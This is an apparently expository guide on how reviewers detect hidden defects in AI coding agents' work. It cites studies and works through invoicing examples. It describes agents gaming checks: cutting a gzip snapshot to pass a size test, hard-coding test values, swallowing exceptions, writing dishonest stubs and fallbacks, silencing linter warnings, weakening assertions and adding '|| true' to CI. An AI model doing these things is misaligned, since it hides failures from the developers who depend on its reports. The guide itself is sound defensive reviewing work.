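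A log of the agent's session, if one exists, can help explain why constants in the program match those in a test. If the agent opened the test file and then typed the same constants into the program, it probably copied them. The TestJack instructions allow such logs only as supporting evidence and require every finding to be based on something the auditor can run or point to in the code. That seems right, since an agent can also read a test to learn what the user wants, as a careful programmer would.

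### A compressed file cut to length

Neither the search for literals nor a change of input would have been much use against the most striking example in the audit. The task involved saving compressed snapshots of a running program in gzip, a common compression format. A test compared the lengths of two compressed results and required one to be smaller. The agent's code, written in the language Go, included these lines:

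```go
if len(compData) >= len(baseComp) && len(baseComp) > 0 {
    compData = compData[:len(baseComp)-1]
}
```

If the new snapshot is at least as long as the baseline, the code cuts bytes off the end until it is one byte shorter. For example, if the baseline is 500 bytes and the new snapshot is 520, the code keeps the first 499 bytes and discards the other 21. The test passes, but the snapshot is corrupt because a gzip file ends with a checksum and a record of the original length.

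This resembles a stored answer, but the agent has forced a property of the output instead of copying a value. Looking for suspicious literals doesn't help, because the only literals in the code are 0 and 1. Changing the input doesn't help either if the reviewer still measures the length, because the code makes that comparison pass every time. The check has to use the output as intended. Yao and colleagues recommend building a snapshot and decompressing it, a test that would have failed at once.

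The agent also left the comment "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible" in this block. The comment is short and accurate and doesn't try to justify the code, so a rule against long justifications would not have flagged it. A reviewer who searched the comments for "force" would have found it.

### Guards in the wrong place

Guards are harder to judge because good programs also contain many of them. The best evidence on how often agents misplace them comes from security research. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents repair memory bugs in C and C++ programs. Each bug came with an input that crashes the program.

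They started with PatchAgent, an existing repair tool that decides where to look by reading the code. They ran it ten times on each bug and selected the 24 bugs it never patched. In 9 of the 24, it never found or examined the correct place for the repair. In another 9, it looked at the right line but then edited something else. In the remaining 6, it stayed at the right line, but its patches didn't compile or didn't stop the crash.

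The researchers chose these bugs because PatchAgent had repeatedly failed on them, so 9 out of 24 is not a general error rate. They also defined the correct place for a fix as wherever the developers had patched the bug, though they warn elsewhere in the paper that developers often fix symptoms themselves. The result does show that finding the correct place and staying with it are separate difficulties, and that each accounted for the same number of these failures.

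The main experiment is more relevant to hidden defects because it examined patches that had passed their checks. Codex and the researchers' own tool, Kumushi, both running GPT-5.2, tried to repair 178 bugs. Together they produced 305 patches that stopped the original crash, passed the project's tests and survived 12 hours of *fuzzing*, in which a program generates altered inputs to provoke further crashes. Three raters judged each patch without knowing which tool had written it, and found that 57 (19%) fixed only the symptom.

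Of those 57 patches, 20 added a guard right at the crash without stopping the invalid data arriving from elsewhere in the program. Another 9 repaired one caller of a faulty function and left its other callers exposed, as the multiplication in `invoice_amount` does. Only 3 blocked the particular input that had caused the crash. Fuzzing may partly explain why there were so few of these, since altered inputs are good at exposing a branch that recognises only the original.

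The raters were graduate students in software security and agreed on about four in five patches, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain. GPT-5.2 is also no longer a current model. The researchers were testing their own tool, Kumushi, which wrote 23 of the symptom fixes, compared with 34 for Codex.

One of the bugs was in libsndfile, a library that reads audio files. For one compressed format, its decoder unpacks sound in groups and relies on each block having the right size. With $c$ channels and a block of $B$ bytes, the condition is that

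$$B - 4c \text{ is a positive multiple of } 4c.$$

For stereo, $c = 2$, and a block of 1,024 bytes works because it leaves $1{,}024 - 8 = 1{,}016$ bytes, or 127 groups of 8. A block of 1,020 bytes leaves 1,012, or 126.5 groups. If a malformed file declares such a size, the decoder writes past the end of its memory.

Kumushi checked the block size when the program opened the file and rejected files that broke the rule. Codex put checks inside the decoding loop so that the loop stopped writing when it ran out of room. Both fixes stop the crash, but with Codex's patch the program still accepts and decodes a file whose declared layout makes no sense. Codex had stated the correct condition in its reasoning, then dropped most of that condition after reading more code. A reviewer with access to the reasoning could have asked why.

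The tools swapped roles on a bug in mruby, an implementation of the Ruby language. The program tried to read the second entry of a table that had only one. Kumushi added a check on the position before the read. Codex wrote a small program to inspect mruby's compiled instructions and found that the compiler had lengthened an instruction after setting the destination of a jump. The jump therefore landed one byte off, and the program began reading data as instructions. Kumushi's check stopped the crash, but the compiler still produced bad instructions.

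These cases suggest a way to test a guard. The reviewer takes the bad value that the guard catches, finds out which part of the program produced it, and asks who else receives it. In the invoicing program, one line is enough:

```python
assert parse_amount("1.234,50", "de_DE") == 1234.50
```

This fails, because the agent left `parse_amount` as it was.

Wang and colleagues hope that software will eventually do this sorting by flagging patches that touch only the functions active at the moment of the crash. That check would probably flag many good repairs, since roughly 60% of the fixes in an earlier study they cite changed one of those functions. In another of their cases, both tools edited the same spot in the XML library libxml2, but the raters called one patch a repair of the root cause and the other a symptom fix. The patches differed in the condition they enforced. A patch's location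 can be a reason to check where the bad value comes from, but it doesn't show whether the patch repairs the root cause.

A guard may also be worth having even if it doesn't fix the defect. The checks in Codex's decoding loop prevent the program from overwriting memory, which matters in a library that opens untrusted files. It would be honest to include them along with the check on the block size, or to ship them first and say that the cause is still unfixed.

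### Patches that overfit their tests

The problem is much older than coding agents. Researchers in automated program repair have been writing software that fixes other software for well over a decade. GenProg, a system from 2012, made random changes to a faulty program, combined the results and judged the variants by running tests on them. Researchers call a patch *plausible* if it passes the available tests, and say that a plausible patch *overfits* the tests if it isn't correct in general. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites papers on overfitting patches going back to 2015.

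GenProg could overfit to tests without understanding their purpose or intending to cheat. Overfitting requires only a search for code that passes and a test suite that some incorrect code can pass. This is a good reason not to infer intent from a special-case branch, although a modern agent, unlike GenProg, can read the test and understand what it is doing.

The problem persists with language models. Yao and colleagues cite a 2024 manual inspection of one agent's results on SWE-bench, a widely used set of real programming tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97% when patches that had passed only because of weak tests or leaked solutions were excluded.

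In a September 2026 study, Cai and colleagues looked at why repairs go wrong. Three models tried to repair 832 known bugs in Java programs, and the researchers examined 812 of the patches by hand. They found that 72.7% contained what they call a *repair hallucination*, which means the patch looks reasonable but doesn't follow from the evidence about the bug. In 45.9% of these, the model misidentified where the failure came from, and in 18.5% it chose the wrong repair strategy.

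The 72.7% includes patches that didn't compile or that failed the developers' tests, which any ordinary project would have caught, so it is not a rate of hidden defects. GPT-5, the best of the three models on most of the tasks that tested understanding, is also a generation behind current models. But the kind of mistake carries over. The researchers asked the models to predict which lines of a program would run during a test, and inspected 44 of the poor predictions. In 39 of them, the model had misjudged branches such as if-else statements. A model that makes this mistake could easily add a condition in the wrong place, or one that the program doesn't need, without trying to game a test.

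### How special cases pile up

A single special case is usually easy to remove. The trouble starts when a customer reports that an invoice for 12,50 came to 1,250,000 and somebody asks the agent to fix that as well:

```python
def invoice_amount(text, locale):
    amount = parse_amount(text, locale)
    if locale == "de_DE":
        if "." in text:
            amount *= 1000
        else:
            amount /= 100
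    return amount
```

Now "1.234,50" and "12,50" are both handled correctly. But a customer who types "12" is billed 0.12, and one who types "12,5" is billed 1.25. Each error will lead to another complaint and, if the agent continues in the same way, another branch. The academic quoted earlier saw rules of thumb pile up like this in a real project.

The number of possible paths grows much faster than the number of tests. If each complaint adds one independent condition and one test, $k$ complaints produce up to $2^k$ paths but only $k$ tests. After ten complaints, there are ten tests for as many as 1,024 paths.

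The branches also make the correct repair look like a mistake. Suppose somebody gives `parse_amount` its table of separators. It now returns 1234.50 for "1.234,50", but `invoice_amount` still multiplies that by 1000, so the customer gets a bill for 1,234,500. The original test fails for the first time in months, and the repair seems to have broken it. An agent that judges its work by the tests may well undo the repair. A reviewer who finds special cases around a function should therefore consider removing all of them in the same change that repairs the function.

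SlopCodeBench is a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own code as requirements grow. It tracks the code's quality by measuring verbosity and structural erosion, but neither measure identifies workarounds. The two-line branch for "1.234,50" would barely affect either one, and a long-winded, badly organised function can still be correct. A rising score suggests that the code is getting harder to review, and special cases are only one possible reason.

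### Special cases with a source

Many special cases are simply correct, because the world has exceptions and software has to follow them. Germany taxes most goods at 19% but books at 7%, so a German shop's program needs something like this:

```python
# Reduced rate: German VAT Act, section 12(2)
rate = 0.07 if item.kind == "book" else 0.19
```

A good test for this line will include a book and expect 7%, so the search for literals will find a match. The match is harmless because the number comes from a statute that predates the test and that anyone can look up.

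File formats can also require special cases. Excel stores dates as day numbers, and its default calendar includes 29 February 1900, a day that never existed. Excel copied this error from an older spreadsheet program so that it could open that program's files. Code that converts these numbers into dates needs a branch at day 60. A reviewer who doesn't know this history could easily mistake the branch for one an agent added to pass a single test.

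Hardware faults can lead to even stranger code. Some early Pentium processors divided certain numbers incorrectly, and programs detected the faulty chips by dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and checking the result. Published descriptions of the fault explain why the code needs these two arbitrary-looking numbers, which would normally be a very bad sign in a condition. Changing them slightly wouldn't help a reviewer here, because the faulty chips got nearly all other divisions right.

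In each of these examples, the reason for the special case comes from a source outside the tests, such as a law, a format's documentation or a manufacturer's description of a fault. The task description can also be such a source, although the Open Library case shows that its wording may be ambiguous. The reviewer should check the source rather than rely on a comment that cites it, for the reasons given in the last section.

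The branch must also apply to everything the source covers. If the shop's test used a copy of *Faust* and the agent had written `item.title == "Faust"`, the statute would still be real and the tax on that book would be right, but every other book would be taxed at 19%. Testing a second title would expose this, just as "2.345,60" exposed the branch in `parse_amount`. If the reviewer finds no source for a value other than the tests, it is sensible to treat the value as a hard-coded answer until somebody produces the rule behind it.

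## Swallowed errors, fallbacks, stubs and silenced warnings

A German amount above a million crashed the program under both patches in the last section. A crash at least gets somebody's attention, and the error message shows which line failed and on what text. An agent that receives the complaint "the program crashes on large German invoices" can stop the crash without repairing the function:

```python
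def parse_amount(text, locale):
    try:
        return float(text.replace(",", ""))
    except Exception:
        return 0.0
```

For "1.234.567,00", the two dots left in the text make Python raise an *exception*, an error signal that stops the program unless some code catches it. The handler, the part after `except`, catches it and returns 0.0, so the program records an invoice for more than 1.2 million euros as zero.

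The zero then enters the customer's bill, the monthly total and the tax return. An accountant may notice weeks later that 1.2 million euros are missing, but by then nothing shows that `parse_amount` was the cause. Later code can't catch the mistake either, because zero is a valid amount for something like a free sample. Returning `None`, Python's value for "nothing", would be slightly better, because the program would fail as soon as it tried to add `None` to a total.

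`except Exception` also catches far more than badly formatted amounts. If somebody later misspells `replace`, every call will raise an error, the handler will catch it, and every invoice will total zero.

Logging an error doesn't help much if the rest of the program still receives a normal answer. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), a framework for inspecting AI-generated code, gives the example of a function that logs a warning when it fails to save data, but returns the same "ok" status as after a successful save. The function lacks what Parris calls *failure truthfulness*, the property that a system's visible outputs accurately reflect whether it succeeded or failed.

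The check is to give the function something it can't handle and require an error:

```python
def test_unreadable_amount():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        parse_amount("twelve", "en_US")
```

This test passes only if the call raises a `ValueError`, Python's exception for a value that has the right type but unusable content. The version that returns 0.0 fails the test.

### A handler that imitates the expected error

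Unfortunately, an agent can satisfy this test with a handler that is just as broad. Suppose it has added the table of separators, which covers the United States and Germany, and then wrapped everything up like this:

```python
def parse_amount(text, locale):
    try:
        thousands, decimal = SEPARATORS[locale]
        return float(text.replace(thousands, "").replace(decimal, "."))
    except Exception:
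        raise ValueError("invalid amount")
```

This error is correct for "twelve". But when a customer in Paris types a valid "12,50", the function finds no entry for France, and the handler reports that failure as "invalid amount" too. Retyping the number won't help. The support staff will probably think she is making a mistake, because the message is about her input and not the missing table entry.

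`test_unreadable_amount` would pass even if the function didn't work at all. If the agent misspelled `SEPARATORS`, for example, every call would fail with a `NameError`, and the handler would convert it to the `ValueError` that the test checks for.

*OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for software engineering agents, has a guideline that fits this case: handle expected failures at the correct layer, and don't swallow unexpected ones. In `parse_amount`, the only expected failure is the conversion to a number, so the handler should cover only that step:

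```python
def parse_amount(text, locale):
    thousands, decimal = SEPARATORS[locale]
    number = text.replace(thousands, "").replace(decimal, ".")
    try:
        return float(number)
    except ValueError as error:
        raise ValueError(f"invalid amount: {text}") from error
```

A missing country now causes a `KeyError`, so the developers will see the actual error. To check for an imitating handler, a reviewer can trigger a second, unrelated failure, here by making a call with the locale `fr_FR`, and see whether it looks different from the first. The reviewer shouldn't rely on an automatic checker for this, because Pylint, a widely used checker for Python, doesn't apply its rule against broad handlers when the handler raises its own exception.

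### How often agents write broad handlers

The largest count comes from *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), which examined 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) by five AI coding tools in 6,299 public GitHub repositories. The researchers counted a commit as AI-authored only if the project's history contained an explicit trace of the tool, such as the account name of GitHub's Copilot agent, an Anthropic email address or a line naming the tool as co-author. Two of them checked 100 of these commits by hand. One commit could no longer be found, and the other 99 were correctly attributed.

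The researchers ran automatic checkers on each commit's changed files, before and after the commit, and counted only new issues on lines the commit had changed. They found 484,366 issues. The most common kind was broad exception handling, with 41,374 cases, or 8.5% of all issues and 14.9% of those in Python code. That is about 14 broad handlers per 100 commits, all of them in the 9.1% of commits that introduced any issue.

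One example is from ArchiveBox, where Claude Code wrote a routine that loads data from a file and handles errors with `except: pass`. This catches every exception and does nothing, so if the file is damaged, the program continues without the data. The code was fixed within hours, in response to review comments from cubic-dev-ai, according to the fix's title.

Of the 464,900 issues the researchers could follow, 105,364 (22.7%) were still in the latest version of the project. The rate was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those older than nine months, which suggests that developers remove most issues early or not at all. These figures cover every kind of issue, including unused variables, and Liu and colleagues give no separate rate for handlers. They also count an issue as removed if somebody deleted the whole file.

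A broad handler can signal a defect, but some programs need one at the outermost level, for instance to keep a web server running after a single request fails. The automatic checkers also produce false positives. In a hand-checked sample, about 86% of the reported issues were real. Because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, the study has no human comparison group and can't show that agents write more of these handlers than people do.

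Parris compared 955 files attributed to AI with 955 attributed to humans, matched by language and size. His scanner flagged suppressed exceptions 263 times in the AI files and 185 times in the human files, a ratio of 1.42. His earlier comparison of 300 files on each side gave 61 and 43, the same ratio. The result is plausible, but Parris is the paper's only author and also built the scanner. He did not match the files by what the programs do, and code that uses a network needs more error handling than code that does arithmetic.

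### Fallbacks that hide the requested method

A default such as 0.0 looks suspicious once somebody sees it. A fallback can produce output that looks entirely reasonable, which makes it harder to notice. Goedecke, in *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, describes this from his work with Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. His main example is a wiki whose pages a program should group by topic. A developer might ask for the Louvain method, which treats the pages as a network and looks for clusters with many links among their members. Goedecke writes that an agent will usually go on to build a simpler path in case Louvain fails, such as grouping the pages alphabetically. In outline, the code looks like this:

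```python
def group_pages(pages):
    try:
        return louvain_groups(pages)
    except Exception:
        return group_by_first_letter(pages)
```

Both paths return groups of pages. If the server lacks the library that `louvain_groups` needs, every call takes the second path and the wiki still shows groups. The developer can't tell which method produced them and may conclude that Louvain works badly without having seen its output.

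In Goedecke's other examples, an app may return a canned response when its request to an AI model fails, a program that collects data from an outside service may fill the gaps with placeholders, and a clever spam detector may turn into a basic keyword search. He finds such fallbacks most harmful in prototypes, because people tend to judge the idea by the prototype's results without reading the code. When an existing product is changed, a developer reads the diff before release and can delete the fallback.

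A little arithmetic shows how misleading the results can be. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the requested method, $b$ the accuracy of the fallback, and $q$ the share of cases in which the fallback runs. A benchmark then measures

$$m = (1-q)\,a + q\,b.$$

Suppose the clever spam detector is right 95% of the time and the keyword search 70% of the time, and the keyword search handles 40% of the messages. The benchmark would then show a combined accuracy of 85%. A developer hoping for 90% would abandon the detector, even though it beats that target on its own.

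Counting how often the fallback runs gives $q$ and exposes the problem. It's better still to record which path handled each message and score the two groups separately, because the messages on which the clever method fails may not be typical ones. In a prototype, the simplest check is to make the fallback fail loudly:

```python
    except Exception as error:
        raise RuntimeError("Louvain failed") from error
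```

If the program now stops, the developer has been looking at alphabetical groups at least some of the time. If it runs through all the pages, Louvain is working and the fallback was unnecessary for this data.

Goedecke's "best guess" is that models learn to include fallbacks during reinforcement learning, because code with a fallback is more likely to succeed. Suppose the requested method works in 80% of training attempts and the scorer accepts the fallback's output in half of the others. Code with the fallback then succeeds 90% of the time, so training favours it. Parris proposes that models learn to swallow errors because human raters punish a crash more than a poor result. He suggests testing this by comparing a model before and after training on human feedback, but has not done so. MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, described in the first section, makes such explanations more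 credible but did not test either one.

Agents may not write more fallbacks than people do. In Parris's comparison, the AI files failed the check for scattered fallbacks 33 times and the human files 35 times. This conflicts only slightly with Goedecke's account, because he was describing fresh output. Parris's AI files came from a collection of code that agents had submitted to shared projects, where developers may already have removed some fallbacks. Goedecke also relays, as hearsay, reports from users on an online forum that repeating "DO NOT WRITE FALLBACK CODE" several times in the prompt helps.

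### Stubs

When an agent can't get part of a program to work, it may supply a function that only looks finished. In the invoicing program, this could be the function that sends a copy of each large invoice to the accountants:

```python
def notify_accounting(invoice):
    # TODO: connect to the mail server
    return True
```

The rest of the program takes `True` to mean that the message was sent. A test that checks only the return value will pass. The stubs in the Bun port were of this kind. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of safety failures in coding agents, lists a related incident in which an agent removed a type error by commenting out the broken validation code and leaving TODO notes. The program then presumably accepted data it should have rejected.

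An honest stub raises an error. Python has an exception for this purpose, `NotImplementedError`, and with it the first real invoice would show that the function is unfinished. (Tests often use deliberate stand-ins called mocks, which are a separate matter because they never reach the customer.)

A reviewer can find a dishonest stub by ignoring the return value and looking for the effect, in this case a message in the accountants' inbox. The instructions for TestJack, the auditing system from the last section, include searching for stubs hidden behind a part that the tests exercise. Yao and colleagues also have the auditor list a change's *ghost branches*, the paths that the official tests never run, and decide whether the task requires what each path does. That list is a good place to look for bad handlers and fallbacks too, because tests rarely make the intended method fail and so rarely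 run them.

### Fixed delays

Programs often do several things at once, and one of them may need the result of another. *Synchronisation* means making the second step wait until the first has finished. Suppose the invoicing program uploads each invoice as a file and then emails the customer a link. If the email sometimes goes out too early, an agent may add a pause:

```python
upload = start_upload(invoice)
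time.sleep(2)
send_link(invoice)
```

This works whenever the upload takes less than two seconds. If one upload in 200 takes longer, a test that uploads a single invoice passes 99.5% of the time, and ten runs in a row all pass with a probability of

$$0.995^{10} \approx 95\%.$$

A company that sends 2,000 invoices a day would still send about ten links a day that don't work when the email arrives. The pause has turned a failure that a developer could reproduce into one that seems random. If an upload fails altogether, the program still sends the link.

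The correct version waits for the upload itself:

```python
upload = start_upload(invoice)
upload.result(timeout=60)
send_link(invoice)
```

The middle line waits only until the upload finishes, and raises an error if the upload fails or takes more than a minute. A reviewer can test a fixed delay by slowing down the first step until it takes longer than the pause. If the upload takes five seconds, the first version sends a dead link every time.

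Some delays are correct because the wait itself is required. For example, a program should pause for 30 seconds before retrying a request if the server's documentation specifies that interval.

### Silenced warnings

Every defect so far showed itself only when the program ran. Type checkers and linters look for mistakes without running it. A type checker verifies that each piece of code receives the kind of data it expects, and a linter looks for suspicious patterns. Pylint is a linter, and it would have found the original fault in `parse_amount` before anyone sent a German invoice. It warns about an unused argument, `locale`, which is the root cause of all those wrong bills. An agent that has to produce a clean report can switch the warning off:

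```python
def parse_amount(text, locale):  # pylint: disable=unused-argument
    return float(text.replace(",", ""))
```

The comment removes the warning from the report without changing what the program does, so a reviewer can check it by deleting the comment, running the linter again and reading the message. Unused arguments are often harmless, for instance when a framework always passes a value that a particular function doesn't need. Here the reviewer only has to ask why a function that reads amounts doesn't use the locale.

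A simple search finds most of these comments in a diff:

```
git diff main | grep -E '^\+.*(type: ignore|noqa|pylint: disable|ts-ignore|ts-expect-error|eslint-disable|NOSONAR|nosemgrep)'
```

It won't find a rule that the agent has switched off for the whole project, so the reviewer should also look for changes to the checkers' configuration files.

Some suppressions hide more than the warning they were added for. *CodeCureAgent* (2025), which describes an agent that handles warnings from code checkers, notes that `//NOSONAR` silences every warning on its line. If somebody later adds a real mistake to that line, no warning will appear. The agent first decides whether a warning is correct, then repairs the code if it is and suppresses the warning only if it isn't. That is the right order, although it depends on the agent's judgement of the warning.

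*AgenticTyper* (2026) presents a more open way to do it. Its agents add type information to old JavaScript projects without changing what the programs do. When they can't resolve an error under that restriction, they insert the comment `@ts-expect-error`. They mark actual bugs for a human to review and give a neutral explanation where the code is valid. Unlike the older `@ts-ignore`, this comment triggers a TypeScript error once there is nothing left for it to suppress, so developers can tell when to remove it.

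People silence warnings as well. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show a real example in which a comment suppresses Pylint's warning about a redefined name, next to custom code for writing files. The best available comparison between people and agents covers a slightly different practice, the use of the TypeScript keyword `any`, which makes the type checker accept any use of a value. Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, compared 545 pull requests (proposed changes) by agents with 269 by humans, all involving types. Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, nine times the human average of 0.24. Agents also bypassed the checker more often in two other ways, by asserting that a value has a certain type and by asserting that it isn't missing.

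Part of this gap may come from the size of the changes. Lee and colleagues counted per pull request, and the agents' pull requests probably contained more type-related code overall, since they also used about twice as many different kinds of advanced type features. That difference would hardly explain a ninefold gap. The agents also differed from one another. Cursor added `any` about two and a half times as often as it removed it, while Copilot removed it more often than it added it. The data are from 2025, and current agents may behave differently.

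Among the pull requests that projects either accepted or rejected, they accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of the humans'. Lee and colleagues worry that these shortcuts get through review, because projects accepted 45.8% of all the agents' pull requests and only 25.3% of all the humans'. But projects rejected 42.6% of the agents' and only 2.6% of the humans', so most of the human ones had apparently received no decision.

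A team that relies on an automatic scanner should find out whether suppression comments work on it. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) reports that a security tool from Cisco flags a line that runs arbitrary text as code, but not if the same line ends in `# nosemgrep`. The tool's report doesn't mention or count suppressed findings. Semgrep, the scanner that the tool runs, has an option to ignore such comments. The team can run Semgrep with and without this option and compare the results to list every finding that somebody chose to suppress.

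### When a program should carry on

Many failures shouldn't stop a program. If a word processor can't load its spelling dictionary, it should still open the document. Programmers call this *graceful degradation*, and it is good practice when the failure is expected, the program reports it, and the specification describes what should happen instead.

Suppose the invoicing program shows foreign customers an estimate in their own currency, using exchange rates from an outside service. Such services are sometimes unavailable, and the company has decided that yesterday's rate will do for an estimate:

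```python
def exchange_rate(currency):
    try:
        return fetch_rate(currency), "today"
    except ConnectionError:
        log.warning("rate service unavailable, using yesterday's rate")
        count_fallback("exchange_rate")
        return yesterdays_rate(currency), "yesterday"
```

The handler catches only the failure that the company planned for, so a misspelled function name would still cause a crash. Staff can see the failure in the log, and the function also returns the age of the rate so that the invoice can show the customer "estimate at yesterday's rate". The count matters because a fallback that is fine for an hour may be unacceptable for a month. If the service changes its address, every invoice will use the fallback, and an alarm set at, say, 5% of calls would alert the company on the first day.

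The zero for "1.234.567,00" meets none of the three conditions. Nobody had planned for German amounts to be unreadable, the program reported nothing, and no company would specify that its largest invoices be recorded as zero. The alphabetical wiki is less clear-cut. A developer might well accept alphabetical groups for an hour while Louvain isn't working, but that is for the developer to decide, and in Goedecke's account the agent adds the fallback without being asked.

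## Tests written or changed to pass

An agent with a failing test can also make it pass by editing the test, and the edit may take only one line:

```diff
 def test_german_amount():
-    assert parse_amount("1.234,50", "de_DE") == 1234.50
+    assert parse_amount("1.234,50", "de_DE") > 0
```

The change removes the line marked with a minus sign and adds the one marked with a plus sign. Both are *assertions*, statements that make the test fail if they are false. The old assertion required 1234.50, but the new one requires only a positive number. The faulty `parse_amount` returns 1.2345, so the test passes and the customer still gets a bill for 1.23. This edit does more harm than a special-case branch would, because the project also loses the test that would have caught the next mistake in the same function.

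### What the diff shows

A *weakened assertion* replaces an exact comparison with a looser one, such as "greater than zero" or "not empty". Sometimes the original was too strict. For example, a test that requires the exact wording of an error message will fail when somebody corrects a typo in the message, so checking only the kind of error would be an improvement. To tell whether a looser assertion could hide a defect, a reviewer can look for a wrong result, such as 1.2345 here, that the old assertion rejected and the new one accepts.

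An agent can also run the program, see what comes out and make that the expected value:

```python
assert parse_amount("1.234,50", "de_DE") == 1.2345
```

The diff shows one number replaced by another, as it would after a real change in the requirements. Changing the expected number is worse than loosening the check to `> 0`, because the test will fail when someone later repairs `parse_amount`. Some projects store the program's whole output in snapshot files, and a single command rewrites them all. Running that command is right after an invoice redesign, but it also saves any wrong total on the page. The reviewer should work out the expected value from the requirement, without running the program.

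A *widened tolerance* lets the result differ further from the expected value. Suppose an invoice has three items at 0.99 euros, and the program should calculate 19% tax on the total and round once. The tax is 0.5643, or 0.56 after rounding. If the program rounds on every line instead, it gets 0.19 three times, which makes 0.57. The test fails by one cent, and an agent may respond by allowing two:

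```diff
-    assert tax == pytest.approx(0.56, abs=0.001)
+    assert tax == pytest.approx(0.56, abs=0.02)
```

On an invoice with 1,000 such lines, the program now charges 190.00 instead of 188.10. But tests of decimal arithmetic often need some tolerance, because computers store most decimal fractions inexactly. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. Such an error is far smaller than a cent, so a reviewer can tell from the size of the tolerance whether inexact storage can be the reason for it.

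*Skipping or deleting* a test is easier to see, but it's also common in ordinary maintenance. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study of six Java programs. When tests failed after a change, developers deleted them more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test no longer existed. If `parse_amount` still exists and the program still calls it, the deletion needs another reason. Renaming a test can have the same effect. Pytest, a testing tool for Python, by default runs only functions whose names begin with "test", so renaming `test_german_amount` to `check_german_amount` removes it from the run. Comparing the number of tests that ran before and after the change exposes this.

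A *mock*, a stand-in for part of the program during a test, becomes a problem when it replaces the part that the test is supposed to check:

```python
def test_german_invoice():
    with patch("invoicing.parse_amount", return_value=1234.50):
        assert invoice_amount("1.234,50", "de_DE") == 1234.50
```

This test replaces `parse_amount` with a mock that always returns 1234.50, so the real function never runs and the test passes whatever that function does. The same code would be sensible if it replaced the outside service that supplies exchange rates, since a test shouldn't depend on somebody else's server. Even then, as Hora and Robbes (2026) point out in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, the result is useful only if the mock behaves like what it replaces, and the two can come to differ as the real code changes.

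Finally, an agent can leave the tests alone and relax the *build check*, the automatic run that decides whether a change may go in. Developers call the system that does this continuous integration, or CI. The diff may be as small as this:

```diff
-  run: pytest
+  run: pytest || true
```

Adding `|| true` to a test command means "if the tests fail, run `true` instead", and `true` is a command that always succeeds. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* lists this trick along with lowered coverage thresholds and steps that now run only under certain conditions. *Coverage* is the share of the program's lines that the tests execute. Some of these changes are innocent. If tests cover 800 of 1,000 lines and a developer deletes 200 covered lines that nobody needs, coverage falls from 80% to 75%, although the remaining code is as well tested as before. GitHub's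 guide still calls for an explicit justification every time, which seems sensible because one takes little time to write.

### Four checks, in order

The reviewer should begin by reading the test changes apart from the code changes:

```
git diff main -- tests/ .github/ pyproject.toml
```

In a diff limited to the tests, CI instructions and project settings, deleted lines deserve the most attention. The locations of these files differ between projects. The final diff can also hide an edit: if an agent commits a strict test and then loosens it, the combined diff shows only a new, loose test. Reading the commits one at a time with `git log -p main.. -- tests/` shows the strict version. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) found that when agents' pull requests contained tests, the tests often changed over several commits.

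The next check is to run the old tests on the new code. Here `main` is the project before the change, and `agent` is the agent's version:

```
git worktree add --detach ../old-tests agent
cd ../old-tests
git restore --source=main tests/
pytest
```

These commands make a separate copy of the agent's version, put the original tests back and run them. In the example, `test_german_amount` fails again and reports 1.2345. If the agent also changed the test settings, the reviewer has to restore those too. A failure doesn't prove there is a defect, because the requirement may have changed, but somebody has to explain the failure.

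A passing test gives no evidence about changed lines that it never executes. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents. In the Python projects, the existing tests executed only 27.0% of the lines that the agents had changed, and in 64.8% of the pull requests they executed none of them. In the Java projects, the existing tests executed 61.5% of the changed lines.

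The reviewer then runs the new tests on the old code. If the change repairs a defect, at least one new test must fail, because the old code still has the defect. GitHub's guide requires this for agents' repairs, and Yao and colleagues use the same comparison to find benchmark tests that verify nothing. The assertion `> 0` passes on the old code, so it can't be evidence of a repair.

The test must also fail for the right reason. A new test that imports the `SEPARATORS` table will fail on the old code because the table doesn't exist there, and that failure doesn't show whether the old code misreads German amounts. The reviewer should see the wrong amount, 1.2345, in the failure message. A bad patch can still pass a test that failed for the right reason. The test of `invoice_amount` with "1.234,50" fails on the old code and passes once the agent multiplies by 1000, although that patch gets smaller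 amounts wrong. Running the test on the old code shows that it detects the reported failure, but the reviewer still has to find out what else it would detect.

### Mutation testing

The last check does that by inserting deliberate faults into the code and seeing whether any test fails. Programmers call this *mutation testing*. Each altered copy of the program is a *mutant*, and a test suite *kills* a mutant if at least one test fails on it. Suppose that `parse_amount` now has its correct separator table. The exact test and the loose one deal very differently with the same four faults:

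| Inserted fault | Result for "1.234,50" | Test with `== 1234.50` | Test with `> 0` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return nothing | None | fails | fails |
| Leave the thousands dot in | crash | fails | fails |
| Use American separators everywhere | 1.2345 | fails | passes |
| Multiply the result by 10 | 12345.0 | fails | passes |

The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests kill. With $K$ killed mutants out of $M$, of which $E$ behave exactly like the original,

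$$\text{score} = \frac{K}{M - E}.$$

The exact test scores 4 out of 4 and the loose one 2 out of 4. $E$ accounts for alterations that don't change the program's behavior. For example, if a program adds an amount to a total whenever the amount is greater than zero, a mutant that also adds amounts of zero will produce the same total, so no test could distinguish it from the original.

Software can generate thousands of mutants, but an imperfect score is not evidence of tampering. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) made 60,780 mutants of code from three well-known Python projects. The projects' own tests caught 58.6% of the runnable mutants in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and 16.0% in the part of pandas that reads and writes files. For a single change, a reviewer can ignore the score, insert three or four plausible faults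 by hand and check whether the tests catch them.

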